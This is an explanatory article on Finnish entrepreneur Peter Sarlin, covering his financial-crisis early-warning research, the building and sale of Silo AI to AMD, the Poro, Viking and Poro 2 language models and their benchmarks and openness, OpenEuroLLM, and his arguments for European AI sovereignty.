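# Peter Sarlin on European AI sovereignty and building Silo AI

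## Who is Peter Sarlin, and how did he build Silo AI?

Peter Sarlin is a Finnish machine learning researcher and entrepreneur. In 2017 he co-founded Silo AI, a Helsinki company that did AI research for large European firms and later trained its own language models. He and his co-founders sold it to the American chipmaker AMD in 2024 for $665 million. He now chairs NestAI, which makes AI for defence, and Qutwo, which makes software for firms that expect quantum computers to become useful. He is also a Professor of Practice at Aalto University, just outside Helsinki.

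Peter Sarlin's views on European AI are of interest because he has built an AI company with more than 200 researchers, which few Europeans have done. He has also overseen the training of Poro and Viking, open language models for smaller European languages, and has since funded university professorships through his Foundation PS. *Aalto Founder Talks #6*, Aalto University's announcement of a public interview with him, describes him as "a leading voice on European AI competitiveness and sovereignty", though Aalto is not a neutral judge because he is a professor there.

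A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and use, even if its makers don't publish the training data or code.

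Sarlin is associated with the cause of European AI sovereignty, which means Europe's ability to build, run and control the AI it depends on without needing the consent of foreign companies or governments. Sovereignty covers models, computing power, companies, talent and defence, and Europe could have one without another. For example, a European laboratory might train an excellent model of its own on chips whose export a foreign government can block.

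### Predicting financial crises

Before building Silo AI, Sarlin researched banking crises. He studied early warning, which means using a country's credit, house prices, share prices and public finances in a given quarter to estimate how likely a financial crisis is in the next year or two. His doctorate is in machine learning, and 4YFN's *Peter Sarlin*, a speaker biography from a start-up event, lists academic posts at Imperial College London, the London School of Economics, the University of Technology Sydney and Goethe University Frankfurt, along with work at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

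Sarlin and Peltonen (2011) gave the first well-developed answer, a map, in *Mapping the State of Financial Stability*. They described each country in each quarter by 14 indicators, so every observation was a point in a 14-dimensional space, which nobody can view directly. A self-organising map, a method Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, flattens that space onto a two-dimensional grid while keeping similar points as close together as possible.

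Each node in the grid holds a profile, meaning one value for every indicator. The algorithm assigns each observation to the node with the nearest profile. It then resets each node's profile to a weighted average of the observations assigned to that node and, at a lower weight, those assigned to neighbouring nodes. It repeats both steps many times. Including the neighbours' observations makes the result a map, because nodes near each other end up with similar profiles. Without them, each node would follow only its own data and the method would reduce to ordinary clustering, where the position of one group relative to another has no meaning.

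Sarlin and Peltonen used quarterly data from 1990 to 2010 on 28 countries, 10 advanced and 18 emerging. To define a crisis without relying on opinion, they combined five measures of market stress, such as falling share prices and a volatile exchange rate, into an index. A crisis began when a country's index rose above the 90th percentile of its own history, which gave 94 events. They also trained the map with labels that marked each quarter as before, during or after a crisis, or as calm. They accepted slightly worse predictions to make the map easier to read.

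The finished map has 137 nodes in four regions, one for each stage of the cycle: pre-crisis, crisis, post-crisis and tranquil. An analyst can use a country's latest figures to find its place on the map and follow its movement between regions. For a numerical warning, the analyst looks up how often observations at the country's node came within 18 months of a crisis. On the map, the early signs of trouble are strong growth in share prices and high valuations. The late signs are fast growth in output and credit, and a government budget surplus, which most people would take for a sign of health.

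Sarlin and Peltonen compared the map's predictions with those of a logit model, the standard statistical tool for the job, which adds up weighted indicators and turns the sum into a probability. On the training data, which ran to early 2005, the map missed 19% of pre-crisis quarters and raised false alarms in 31% of the others. The logit model missed 31% and raised false alarms in 19%. The map's result is less impressive than it looks, because the two researchers kept only maps that were at least as useful as the logit model on those same data. The test on 2005 to 2009 is better evidence, and they report that the map did as well as the logit model or better, but that test largely covers one global crisis that hit many countries at once.

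Which of the two models should a central bank prefer? It depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, and on how rare crises are. Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a way to put both into one number. As Holopainen and Sarlin later set it out in *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), the policymaker's loss from using a model is

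Loss = μ·P₁·T₁ + (1−μ)·P₂·T₂

Here μ is the weight the policymaker puts on missed crises, between 0 and 1, and 1−μ is the weight on false alarms. P₁ and P₂ are the shares of pre-crisis and calm periods in the data. T₁ is the fraction of pre-crisis periods that the model misses, and T₂ is the fraction of calm periods in which it raises a false alarm.

A loss means little without something to compare it with, and the comparison Sarlin chose is a policymaker who has no model at all. She can never sound the alarm, in which case she misses every crisis and loses μ·P₁. Or she can always sound it, and lose (1−μ)·P₂. She would pick the cheaper of the two. The usefulness of a model is what it saves her:

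Usefulness = min(μ·P₁, (1−μ)·P₂) − Loss

Suppose that 10% of periods come before a crisis, that the model misses 20% of those, and that it raises false alarms in 15% of calm periods. A policymaker with μ = 0.8 has a loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016 from missed crises and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.027 from false alarms, or 0.043 in all. Without the model, her best choice is never to sound the alarm, at a loss of 0.08. The model therefore saves her 0.037, which is 46% of what a perfect model would save. The same model looks very different to policymakers with other priorities:

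| Weight on missed crises (μ) | Loss with the model | Loss without it | Usefulness | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0775 | 0.05 | −0.0275 | below zero |
| 0.7 | 0.0545 | 0.07 | 0.0155 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 0.08 | 0.037 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.09 | 0.0585 | 65% |

Someone who minds a false alarm exactly as much as a missed crisis would do better to throw this model away. (In practice she would first raise the probability at which it triggers a warning, and so trade some false alarms for missed crises.)

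The shares P₁ and P₂ were new, and Sarlin's own earlier paper shows why they matter. The 2011 loss function left them out. With μ at 0.5, which Sarlin and Peltonen described as equal concern about both errors, the logit model had a usefulness of 0.25 on the training data and the map did slightly better. But only about 20% of the quarters were pre-crisis ones. Out of 100 quarters, the map would miss about 4 of the 20 pre-crisis ones and raise about 25 false alarms, while the logit model would miss about 6 and raise about 15. A policymaker who weighed the two errors equally would make fewer mistakes by ignoring both models and never sounding the alarm, since she would miss only the 20 pre-crisis quarters. The newer formula reproduces the 2011 result at μ = 0.8, which counts a missed pre-crisis quarter four times as much as a false alarm, so the 2011 setting of 0.5 implicitly included that preference.

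Sarlin's 2013 paper added the percentage in the last column of the table, which shows how far a model falls short of perfection. It also introduced the option to give some observations more weight, so that a missed crisis in a large economy can count more than one in a small economy.

Alessi and Detken, two economists whose simpler loss function Sarlin had extended, replied in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2014). They argued that his version is not robust to small changes in μ and is hard to use for policy, and they recommended staying with the simpler one. They have a point, because when crises make up 10% of the data, moving μ from 0.8 to 0.9 in Sarlin's formula is equivalent to moving the weight in the simpler formula from about 0.31 to 0.5, and few officials could say with confidence which of the two they meant. But the rarity of crises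 affects the number of false alarms under either formula, so leaving it out makes the weight more stable but harder to interpret.

In *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) addressed a related weakness. They noted that the best warning threshold tends to jump around when researchers re-estimate a model on new data, and they proposed two other ways of setting it.

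The 2015 paper with Markus Holopainen is the closest of these to what Sarlin later did for a living. Holopainen and Sarlin compared older statistical techniques with machine learning methods for predicting crises, using data from 15 European Union countries between 1976 and 2014. They tested all the methods under identical conditions, first on randomly divided data and then more strictly, with each prediction based only on past data. Machine learning methods such as neural networks generally did better, but many of the differences in rank were too small to be statistically reliable. That caution seems right, since the dataset contains only 15 crises. The firmer finding was that combining several models improved the results. Holopainen and Sarlin also mention that several of their methods ran on an interactive online platform owned by a company called Infolytika.

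### From Infolytika to Silo AI

Sarlin founded Infolytika in 2011, the year of the map paper, and kept it alongside his academic work. He gives the fullest account of what came next in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* from early 2025. After spending most of his career abroad, he moved back to Finland in 2017 and decided not to return to a tenured professorship. Instead, he and five co-founders (Tero Ojanperä, Johan Kronberg, Juha Hulkko, Kaj-Mikael Björk and Ville Hulkko) spun Silo AI out of Infolytika. Sarlin continued his research at first, and the 2021 paper on warning thresholds lists his affiliations as two Helsinki institutions and Silo AI.

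The founders wanted to keep large European companies competitive and to give AI researchers a reason to stay in Europe. Unusually for an AI company with such ambitions, Silo AI funded itself by working as a hired research and development partner. Clients paid for a team of its researchers to work on a hard problem, and Sarlin names Rolls-Royce, Philips, Allianz, T-Mobile and Honda among them. Until 2022 the company took no venture capital and grew on revenue from customers.

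This kind of business can only grow so fast, because more projects need more researchers, and until investors come in, the company has to find the money for their salaries itself. Sarlin told The Innovator that Silo AI "was never intended to be a platform play with hyper growth". By the time it raised money, it had more than 200 AI researchers. Some of them came from other founders' teams, because Silo AI also "acquired a few companies", which Sarlin says fuelled its expansion.

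The Innovator, 4YFN and Aalto University all call Silo AI "Europe's largest private AI lab", but none of them says what measure of size it is using. For most of its independent life, Silo AI was nearer to a very specialised engineering consultancy than to a lab like OpenAI, where researchers spend investors' money on ever larger models of their own. Paying customers are decent evidence that the work was useful, and a company without venture investors has nobody pressing it for a quick sale. But a consultancy's best work tends to end up inside its clients' products, and it has to earn its money again with the next project.

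Silo AI seems to have raised money in 2022 to solve that problem. Sarlin says the company raised "strategic capital" to turn from research partnerships into a product business and to release open multilingual models trained on European languages. To do this, it launched a generative AI arm, SiloGen, in 2023. SiloGen offered companies language models and the software to adapt them to their own data. Its selling point was the one Sarlin gives for Silo AI as a whole, AI that organisations "own and control". A bank or a manufacturer that holds a model's parameters can keep using the model without having to accept an American provider's prices and terms, as it would if it rented one. The same effort produced the Poro and Viking models.

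Sarlin's commercial argument to clients was consistent with this. He told The Innovator that the winners would be companies that build AI into the features of their own products and so find new revenue, whereas consultants usually sell AI as a way to cut costs. In his view, better products bring in more data, which in turn improves the AI. This advice suits a seller of custom research, since a company that follows it needs its own AI more than a subscription to someone else's chatbot.

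### After AMD

Sarlin stayed on after the sale as a corporate vice president at AMD and head of AMD Silo AI. A press release from Nokia (2025), dated 20 November, still listed him as co-founder and chief executive of AMD Silo AI. It also listed him as chairman of NestAI and of PostScriptum, the family office through which he funds and incubates companies. He had left the AMD post by March 2026. So for at least some months, he ran a unit of an American chipmaker while chairing a company whose purpose, he said in the release, is partly "to safeguard Europe's sovereignty".

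NestAI works on what its backers call physical AI, meaning AI that operates machines in the real world. It develops software for unmanned vehicles, autonomous operations, and command and control, the systems commanders use to gather information and direct forces. The uses range from logistics and inspection to surveillance and combat-related defence work. Nokia and Tesi, the Finnish state's investment company, together invested €100 million. Nokia also became a partner, adding its secure networks and sensing technology to NestAI's platforms. In August, Söderlund (2026) reported in *Finska AI-miljardären tar sitt bolag till Sverige* that Sarlin was taking the company into Sweden and promising new jobs there.

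Qutwo is the more speculative of the two. Sarlin founded it with Kaj-Mikael Björk, a fellow co-founder of Silo AI, and Kuan Yen Tan, a co-founder of the Finnish quantum computer maker IQM. It launched in February 2026. Its product, Qutwo OS, sits between a company's existing systems and the computers that run its calculations. According to The Next Web's *Peter Sarlin’s Qutwo hits $380m valuation in an angel round* (2026), the software sorts a customer's computing jobs and sends each to suitable hardware. For now that means conventional machines, some of them running "quantum-inspired" methods, which borrow mathematical ideas from quantum computing but don't need a quantum computer. Quantum hardware is supposed to be added later. Qutwo is working with the retailer Zalando on AI shopping and lifestyle agents, and with the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola on risk analysis, portfolio optimisation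 and fraud detection.

In May 2026 Qutwo raised €25 million from individual investors at a valuation of €325 million. Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch* lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, among the investors, and reports a staff of more than 50 scientists and engineers. It also gives Qutwo's own figure of more than €20 million in contracted revenue since February. The Next Web, citing Sifted, reports that the €20 million was already signed at launch. Contracts signed by then would reflect Sarlin's old client relationships more than demand for a new product. Either way, the contracts are promises of future payment, and the valuation is roughly 16 times their value.

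The Next Web attributes the price mostly to Sarlin himself, which is hard to dispute for a company that had launched three months earlier. If useful quantum computers are slow to arrive, Qutwo will be left selling a layer of conventional AI software, competing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have their own quantum platforms and far more customers.

His most recent acquisition looks more like the old Silo AI. Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin’s PostScriptum acquires majority stake in Brillian to accelerate global growth* (2026) reported on 13 November 2026 that the family office had bought control of Brillian, a Finnish AI company whose clients include the German industrial group Siemens and the Swedish audiobook service Storytel. Brillian plans to take on larger projects and expand abroad.

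## How were Poro and Viking built, and how good are they?

Silo AI trained Poro and Viking in 2023 and 2024 with TurkuNLP, a research group at the University of Turku. Both model families were attempts to compensate for a shortage of text. Fewer than six million people speak Finnish natively, and Pyysalo (2025) puts the Finnish text available for training at under 40 billion tokens in *Towards Open Foundation Models for Europe*. Many large models at the time were trained on a trillion tokens or more.

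TurkuNLP had already tried training models on Finnish alone. Its FinGPT family, finished in 2023, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required repeating the same Finnish text about eight times. The 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on tests than the 8-billion-parameter one. Bigger models normally do better, so the extra parameters were probably memorising repeated text.

### The recipe for Poro 34B

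A larger Finnish model therefore needed non-Finnish text. In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) describe how they built a model with 34 billion parameters. Sarlin is one of the paper's eight authors.

They started with the text behind FinGPT and removed two National Library collections that they couldn't share because of copyright, which left 32 billion tokens. About 84% of this came from web crawls and 13% from discussion forums. They trained the model on all of it four times, because earlier research had found that repetition quickly loses value after about four passes.

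Next they added English, because they expected much of what a model learns in one language to carry over to another. Program code made up nearly a third of the mix. They also included pairs of matching Finnish and English sentences, each written as a request to translate followed by the answer. They used each pair in both directions so that the model would connect the two languages directly.

| Text | Tokens available | Passes | Tokens in training | Share |
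|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 32 billion | 4 | 128 billion | 13% |
| English | 542 billion | 1 | 542 billion | 55% |
| Program code | 208 billion | 1.5 | 312 billion | 32% |
| Translation pairs | 8 billion | 1 | 8 billion | under 1% |

The total is about 1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a computing budget is to train a model of this size on about 700 billion. The team deliberately used more because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run. But they couldn't afford to train comparison models with one ingredient left out, so nobody knows how much each ingredient contributed.

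### Poro's results in 2024

Luukkonen and colleagues compared Poro with FinGPT, the code model StarCoder, and three open models of similar size (Llama 33B, MPT 30B and Falcon 40B). The Finnish scores come from FIN-bench, TurkuNLP's own collection of tasks. The English scores are averages over six standard tests, and the code scores are averages over two.

| Model | Finnish | English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
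| Poro 34B | 66.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| Llama 33B | 53.4 | 60.0 | 37.7 |
| MPT 30B | 53.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| FinGPT 8B | 49.7 | 31.5 | – |
| FinGPT 13B | 48.9 | 32.9 | – |
| StarCoder | 45.6 | 35.4 | 49.1 |

Poro clearly performed best in Finnish, and it overtook FinGPT when it was only a tenth of the way through training. By then it had trained on roughly 13 billion Finnish tokens, compared with FinGPT's 300 billion. This looks like strong evidence that training on English and code helps with Finnish.

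But the table also shows Llama 33B and MPT 30B, both trained mostly on English, scoring higher than FinGPT. FIN-bench consists of multiple-choice questions, many of them translated from English and some of them arithmetic, so a model can do well on it without being able to write decent Finnish. The researchers noticed this, so they also ran a writing test. They gave each model 50 Finnish news headlines and 50 thesis titles, had it write five texts for each, and asked GPT-4 to choose between Poro's text and a rival model's.

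Llama's text beat Poro's in only 2% of the news comparisons, which confirmed the suspicion about FIN-bench. But against FinGPT 13B, Poro won 34% of the news comparisons and lost 53%, with the rest tied. Luukkonen and colleagues generously describe this as "falling narrowly behind", and Poro also lost to both FinGPT models on the academic texts. So the added English and code made Poro much better at solving problems posed in Finnish, but it wrote Finnish no better than a model a quarter of its size trained only on Finnish.

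Poro's best results were in translation. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores the overlap between a model's translation and a human one. From English to Finnish, Poro scored 37.6, Google Translate 37.3 and GPT-4 35.3. From Finnish to English, GPT-4 led with 40.2 to Poro's 39.8. These scores come from just 100 fairly simple sentences. When the researchers reran GPT-4 from English to Finnish themselves, it scored 37.5, about level with Poro and Google Translate. On a test of more than 11,000 sentences, Poro also beat three specialised open translation models.

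In TNW's *AI model Poro sets new milestones for multilingual LLMs in Europe* (2024), Sarlin said Poro proved that his team could make a competitive model for a language with little training text. That was true at the time among open models of its size. He also argued that general models treat small languages as a translation exercise and don't represent the culture behind them. He may be right, but a benchmark made largely of translated English questions is poor evidence that Poro did any better.

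### Viking and the share of public research

Viking extended Poro's approach to the other Nordic languages. According to Silo AI's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024), the three models were trained on 2 trillion tokens of Danish, Finnish, Icelandic, Norwegian, Swedish, English and code. Their design is more modern than Poro's and similar to that of Meta's Llama 2, and they can take in 4,096 tokens at once, twice as many as Poro. The 7-billion-parameter model was ready in May 2024, when the 13-billion one was 85% trained and the 33-billion one 65%.

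Silo AI claimed that Viking was the best open model family in every Nordic language, ahead of Llama, Mistral and the Swedish GPT-SW3, with no loss in English. Viking has no paper like Poro's to support this claim, so it deserves less weight. Silo AI conceded that translated tests give only a partial picture.

Public research deserves much of the credit for both model families. TurkuNLP provided the Finnish data, the benchmark and the training software, all from its work on FinGPT. Risto Luukkonen, the first author of the Poro paper, led the FinGPT paper at Turku and then joined Silo AI part-time, according to Silo AI's *Citizens of Silopolis*. The EU paid for Turku's researchers through High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), a project that collects text in many languages and trains models on it. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, provided the computing time. Silo AI mainly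 contributed skilled people, and it would have faced a very large bill without the public contributions.

### Training on AMD's processors

Training ran on LUMI, the publicly funded supercomputer in Kajaani, which has roughly 3,000 nodes with four AMD MI250X processors in each. Most open software for training language models is written for Nvidia's processors and CUDA, the software that programs use to run on them. The FinGPT team therefore worked with AMD to convert the kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, from CUDA to AMD's counterpart, ROCm. Poro's training reused the converted kernels.

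A model of 34 billion parameters is too big to train on one processor, so the software cut its layers into four groups and split the arithmetic within each layer in two. Each copy of the model therefore took up the eight processing units of a single node, where each MI250X counts as two units. The team ran 128 copies side by side on different text and combined their updates after every step of about 4.2 million tokens. SiloGen's *Poro* (2023) gives the total as 512 processors. At the speed reported in the paper, training on 1 trillion tokens would take about 66 days without interruptions. For Viking, Silo AI used up to 4,096 processors at once.

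Sarlin presented Poro to TNW as proof that his team could train large models on an AMD machine "instead of an NVIDIA-based supercomputer". Poro supports that claim, but nobody ran the same training on Nvidia's processors, so it doesn't show which company's are faster or cheaper once the labour of converting software is included.

The experience did make Silo AI unusual. *Viking 7B* (2024) advertised the company's "unmatched experience with training on AMD at scale", and three months later AMD owned the company. To win customers from Nvidia, AMD needs engineers who can show that large models train well without CUDA, and Silo AI's team had done this on thousands of AMD processors. The team gained that expertise because of a public decision to buy LUMI, a supercomputer with AMD chips. If LUMI had used Nvidia's chips, Silo AI would have had much less to offer AMD.

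### Poro 2 and the dependence on Llama

AMD Silo AI and TurkuNLP built Poro 2, released in 2025, through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text. They started from the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of training from scratch as they had before. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) attributes the choice to early experiments, in which the best predictor of how good a model would become in Finnish was how good it already was in English.

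The danger of this method is that a model forgets old skills as it learns new ones. A first mix with 70% Finnish text raised the smaller model's Finnish scores by about 6 points but cost it about 10 in English, with the worst losses in mathematics. The final mix was 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics, or 165 billion tokens in all. The team also dropped two of Poro 34B's ingredients. Repeating the Finnish text brought no reliable gain, and translation pairs improved only translation, and only slightly. (They may still have helped in 2023, when the model had no earlier training to build on.)

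| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish average | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English average | 67.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics in English | 78.0 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Code, first attempt | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| Translation into Finnish | 23.9 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 |

The smaller model gained the most in Finnish but also lost the most in other areas. Zosa and colleagues put its loss in English at 1 point, but that figure excludes mathematics, where it lost 23 points. The larger model maintained its performance in English and mathematics but lost 8.5 points in code.

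They describe the cost as "a fraction" of training from scratch but give no figure. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Poro 2 70B took about a third as much as Poro 34B, and Poro 2 8B about 4%. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on Poro 34B's trillion tokens would have taken about six times as much computing as Poro 2 70B. It would probably also have produced a weaker model, since Pyysalo reckons that a leading one needs tens of trillions of words.

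Poro 2 was cheap for what it delivered, but it depended on Meta. Llama 3.3, another Meta model, generated most of the 1.4 million example answers used to train Poro 2 as an assistant. Pyysalo, who leads Turku's side of the work, lists this dependence as a drawback. A downloaded copy stays usable whatever Meta does, but Meta decides whether to release a better Llama for the next version to build on, and on what terms. This approach gives Europe control over how it uses a model, but not the ability to build one itself.

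AMD has continued to develop the Poro models. In August, AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026) introduced a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that can process 131,072 tokens at once, up from 8,192. A preview of a second version reasons about mathematics in Finnish as well as English. AMD expected Poro 3 later in the year.

### How good current models are in Finnish

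The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because general models have caught up. In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) rebuilt TurkuNLP's benchmark and tested four models on it. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best overall, with less than half the parameters of Poro 2 70B. Poro 2 70B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout came next, and Poro 34B's chat version trailed on most tasks.

Poro 2 did come first at answering questions about a Finnish text when it got no worked example, scoring 0.31 to Gemma's 0.29. With one example, Gemma rose to about 0.59 and Poro 2 fell to 0.16, so Gemma's low first score was probably due to the expected answer format and not to the Finnish. Some of Gemma's lead may come from test questions in its training data, which Google doesn't disclose. Still, these results come from the group that co-developed Poro, which had no reason to favor Google.

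The strongest models of 2026 weren't in that comparison. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested more than 50 models on 30 languages, including Finnish. They observe that a current model can write a Finnish paragraph that reads like a native speaker's, yet accept a suffix that breaks vowel harmony, the rule about which vowels may appear together in a word. A Finnish child would catch that mistake. Across the benchmark, the best model scored 0.36 at spotting bad grammar, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score understates everyday ability because linguists chose sentences that were hard for current models. But a model that writes good Finnish may still be poor at proofreading it.

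Someone who only wants good Finnish has little reason today to choose Poro over a strong general model. The better reasons to choose it are control and openness.

### How open are they?

All the Poro and Viking models have public parameters, but Pyysalo reserves "fully open" for models whose data, training process and licence are open too. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database with Dutch research funding, checks models for each of these. The table combines its entries *Viking* (2026) and *Poro* (2026), the second of which covers Poro 2, with the Poro 34B paper and SiloGen's launch announcement.

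| | Poro 34B | Viking | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, scope unclear | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| Parameters | Public | Public | Public |
| Checkpoints saved during training | Public | Public | None listed |
| Training data | Public, every source named | Main sources named, details unpublished | Meta's undisclosed, the rest public |
| Training code | Public | Not released | Public |

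Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence that allows commercial use. Llama's licence is Meta's own, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't recognise it. AMD Silo AI's *Llama Poro 2 Long Base* calls the model "fully open source" under a Llama licence, which is wrong by both this definition and Pyysalo's. Pyysalo also describes Viking as "fully" open, which is hard to reconcile with its missing code and data details.

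Poro 34B is the most open of the three models, and Poro 2 70B is the most capable. Poro 2 70B's lesser openness is a problem for anyone who wants to know what data it was trained on or to rebuild it without Meta, but it may not matter to a company that only wants to run the model on its own machines.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM aims to build strong models for all the EU's official languages and make everything about them public. The three-year project began in February 2025 with 20 partners and funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, which Sarlin was running at the launch, co-leads it. A project for European independence in AI models therefore has an American-owned company as one of its leaders. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists the other partners, including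 the universities of Turku, Helsinki and Oslo, the supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Jülich, and the AI companies Aleph Alpha and LightOn.

In its first year the project released training datasets and small reference models of about 2 billion parameters, which help researchers compare data before an expensive training run. Its first official language model, Prelude 9B, followed on 2 December 2026. The plan Pyysalo presented in 2025 scheduled the first flagship models for month 18, around August 2026.

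OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement describes a model with about 9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on roughly 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. The partners used 1,024 processors on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that, unlike LUMI, runs on Nvidia chips. They report that on multilingual tests, Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models they compared it with. It can't yet hold a conversation or refuse a harmful request, because the version trained to follow instructions is still to come.

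Prelude is similar to Poro 34B in openness. Prelude has an Apache 2.0 licence, and its parameters, checkpoints, code and training logs are public. The data for the final training phase has not been released yet, and GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out that nobody can reproduce the whole run until it is.

An obvious objection to OpenEuroLLM is that it divides too little money across 20 organisations and more than 35 languages, while each of its commercial rivals spends far more on a single team. Prelude's training mix reflects this, with English, mathematics and code making up 80% and all the other languages sharing the rest. Europe also has parallel projects, such as *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a larger model whose web data and training code are public.

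Pyysalo replies that Europe has the people and data but lacks computing power. The most ambitious European open models had used less than 10% of the computing power Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The partners had already trained several models, and pooling languages makes up for the shortage of text in each. The token counts support him on data, since a fifth of 10 trillion tokens, divided equally, would give every smaller language nearly 60 billion, which is more than the Finnish text TurkuNLP had for FinGPT. His reply answers the complaint about languages better than the one about organisations, because 20 partners still have to agree on how to use any computing time they get.

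Supercomputer time is still short. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) reports that the partners had secured a substantial allocation on four European supercomputers for the rest of the project but would need more. They have since begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters, slightly smaller than Poro 34B.

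## What is his case for European AI sovereignty, and does the sale to AMD fit it?

Sarlin was already calling AI a matter of sovereignty when Silo AI announced Poro in November 2023, but what he most wants Europe to control has since changed. In 2023 and 2024 he talked mainly about language models. By 2025 he was saying that Europe lacked companies with digital products to sell, and in 2026 he turned to defence. He sold Silo AI to AMD, an American chipmaker, during this period.

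### Languages and values

At Poro's launch, Sarlin told VentureBeat that Europe needed models "capturing the value base, the culture, the languages". He made the same point about Viking in TNW's *Silo AI has built a Nordic LLM family* (2024), saying he wanted models that "reflect the values and culture of the Nordic people using them". The intended uses included education and healthcare, where a wrong word or a tactless answer matters more than in advertising copy.

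The part of his case about language is weaker now that strong general models write good Finnish. The part about values is harder to test, but Silo AI's later work weakened it too. An assistant gets much of its manner, such as how blunt it is or what it declines to discuss, from the example answers its developers use in the final stage of training. Meta's Llama 3.3 generated most of those answers for Poro 2, which AMD Silo AI released under Sarlin's leadership, so Poro 2 probably has an American manner even when it answers in Finnish.

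### Open models

Sarlin argued that open models let European companies own what they build. He told TNW in February 2024 that companies could use Poro to "create IP" and a competitive edge, so that the value "stays in Europe with them". In Silo AI's 2023 announcement, *SiloGen launches a consortium to build the world’s largest open LLM*, he said Europe also needed sovereignty over "downstream applications", meaning the products that other companies make from a model. He also cited security, telling VentureBeat that open source was "the most secure way forward" because users can see how developers built a model.

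Open models protect a company from its supplier, but they do this for every company, wherever it is based. An American firm can build on Viking, just as a German firm can build on Llama. Sarlin acknowledged this to VentureBeat when he said the aim was to help "not only European, but any company out there". Whether the profits stay in Europe depends on who owns the company that sells the product, and an open licence doesn't change that.

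### Products and capital

By November 2024 Sarlin was putting the companies first. He told CBN, in the interview *CEO Peter Sarlin on Silo AI's US$665m acquisition by AMD*, that whoever controls the users and the products that contain AI will capture most of the value. A better algorithm from a university, he said, usually earns nothing until someone applies it to a problem in a particular industry, "and that requires you to be part of a product".

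He was more direct in his early 2025 interview with The Innovator. He said Europe needed scalable digital products and the companies to build them, and "that is what Europe is missing". He also said its competitiveness didn't depend on "standalone AI development", though Silo AI had spent the previous two years developing standalone models. The two positions are compatible if the models were always meant as infrastructure for other companies, as he had described them. But in changing his position, he conceded that good European models aren't enough.

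His main remedy is a real single market. A start-up in Finland or Cyprus tends to get stuck in its small home market, because expanding across the EU means dealing with a new set of national rules in each country. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made this complaint in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. Sarlin agreed and signed the EU Inc petition, which asks for a single legal form of company valid across the EU.

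He worries less about money. "I’ve always believed that capital markets are global", he told CBN, and he thinks a good enough project will find private funding. Silo AI's own record supports him. According to CBN, it was profitable by 2019 and doubled in size each year on average until 2022, when it took its first outside investment, from the Swedish private equity firm Altor. (It may have had some help before then. M&M Growth Partners, a Finnish investment firm that counted Silo AI as a portfolio company, had two partners on its board from 2018.)

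But a company that takes global capital can lose its independence. Fortune (2026) reports that European and American AI start-ups raise similar amounts at the early stage, but that 73% of European AI companies' lead investors at the later growth stage are American. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a funding round and often takes a board seat. Sarlin is optimistic that a strong European company can find the money to grow, but he leaves out the influence its investors get in return. He seems to have been more careful about this with NestAI, which raised its money from Nokia and the Finnish state.

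Silo AI never raised enough money to rival OpenAI, and CBN reports that it considered competing directly with OpenAI's general models unwise. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion and Mistral AI, the best-funded French developer of language models, at €5.8 billion. Silo AI's earlier plans were more ambitious. The 2023 consortium, backed by 15 million hours of processor time, was supposed to build the world's largest open language model. The largest model Silo AI went on to train before the sale was Poro, with 34 billion parameters, when an open model called BLUUMI already had 176 billion.

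### Talent and public money

Sarlin wants governments to pay for computing power and research because he thinks both keep talented people in Europe. As he explains it, doctoral and postdoctoral positions last only a few years, so researchers are always looking worldwide for their next job. The best go where the hardest problems and the strongest colleagues are, which is now usually a large technology company. He thinks Europe can keep more of them if it offers permanent posts and computers powerful enough for ambitious work.

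Poro is a good example, since Silo AI could train it only because Finland hosts LUMI. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) similarly argues for more investment and for European-owned digital infrastructure.

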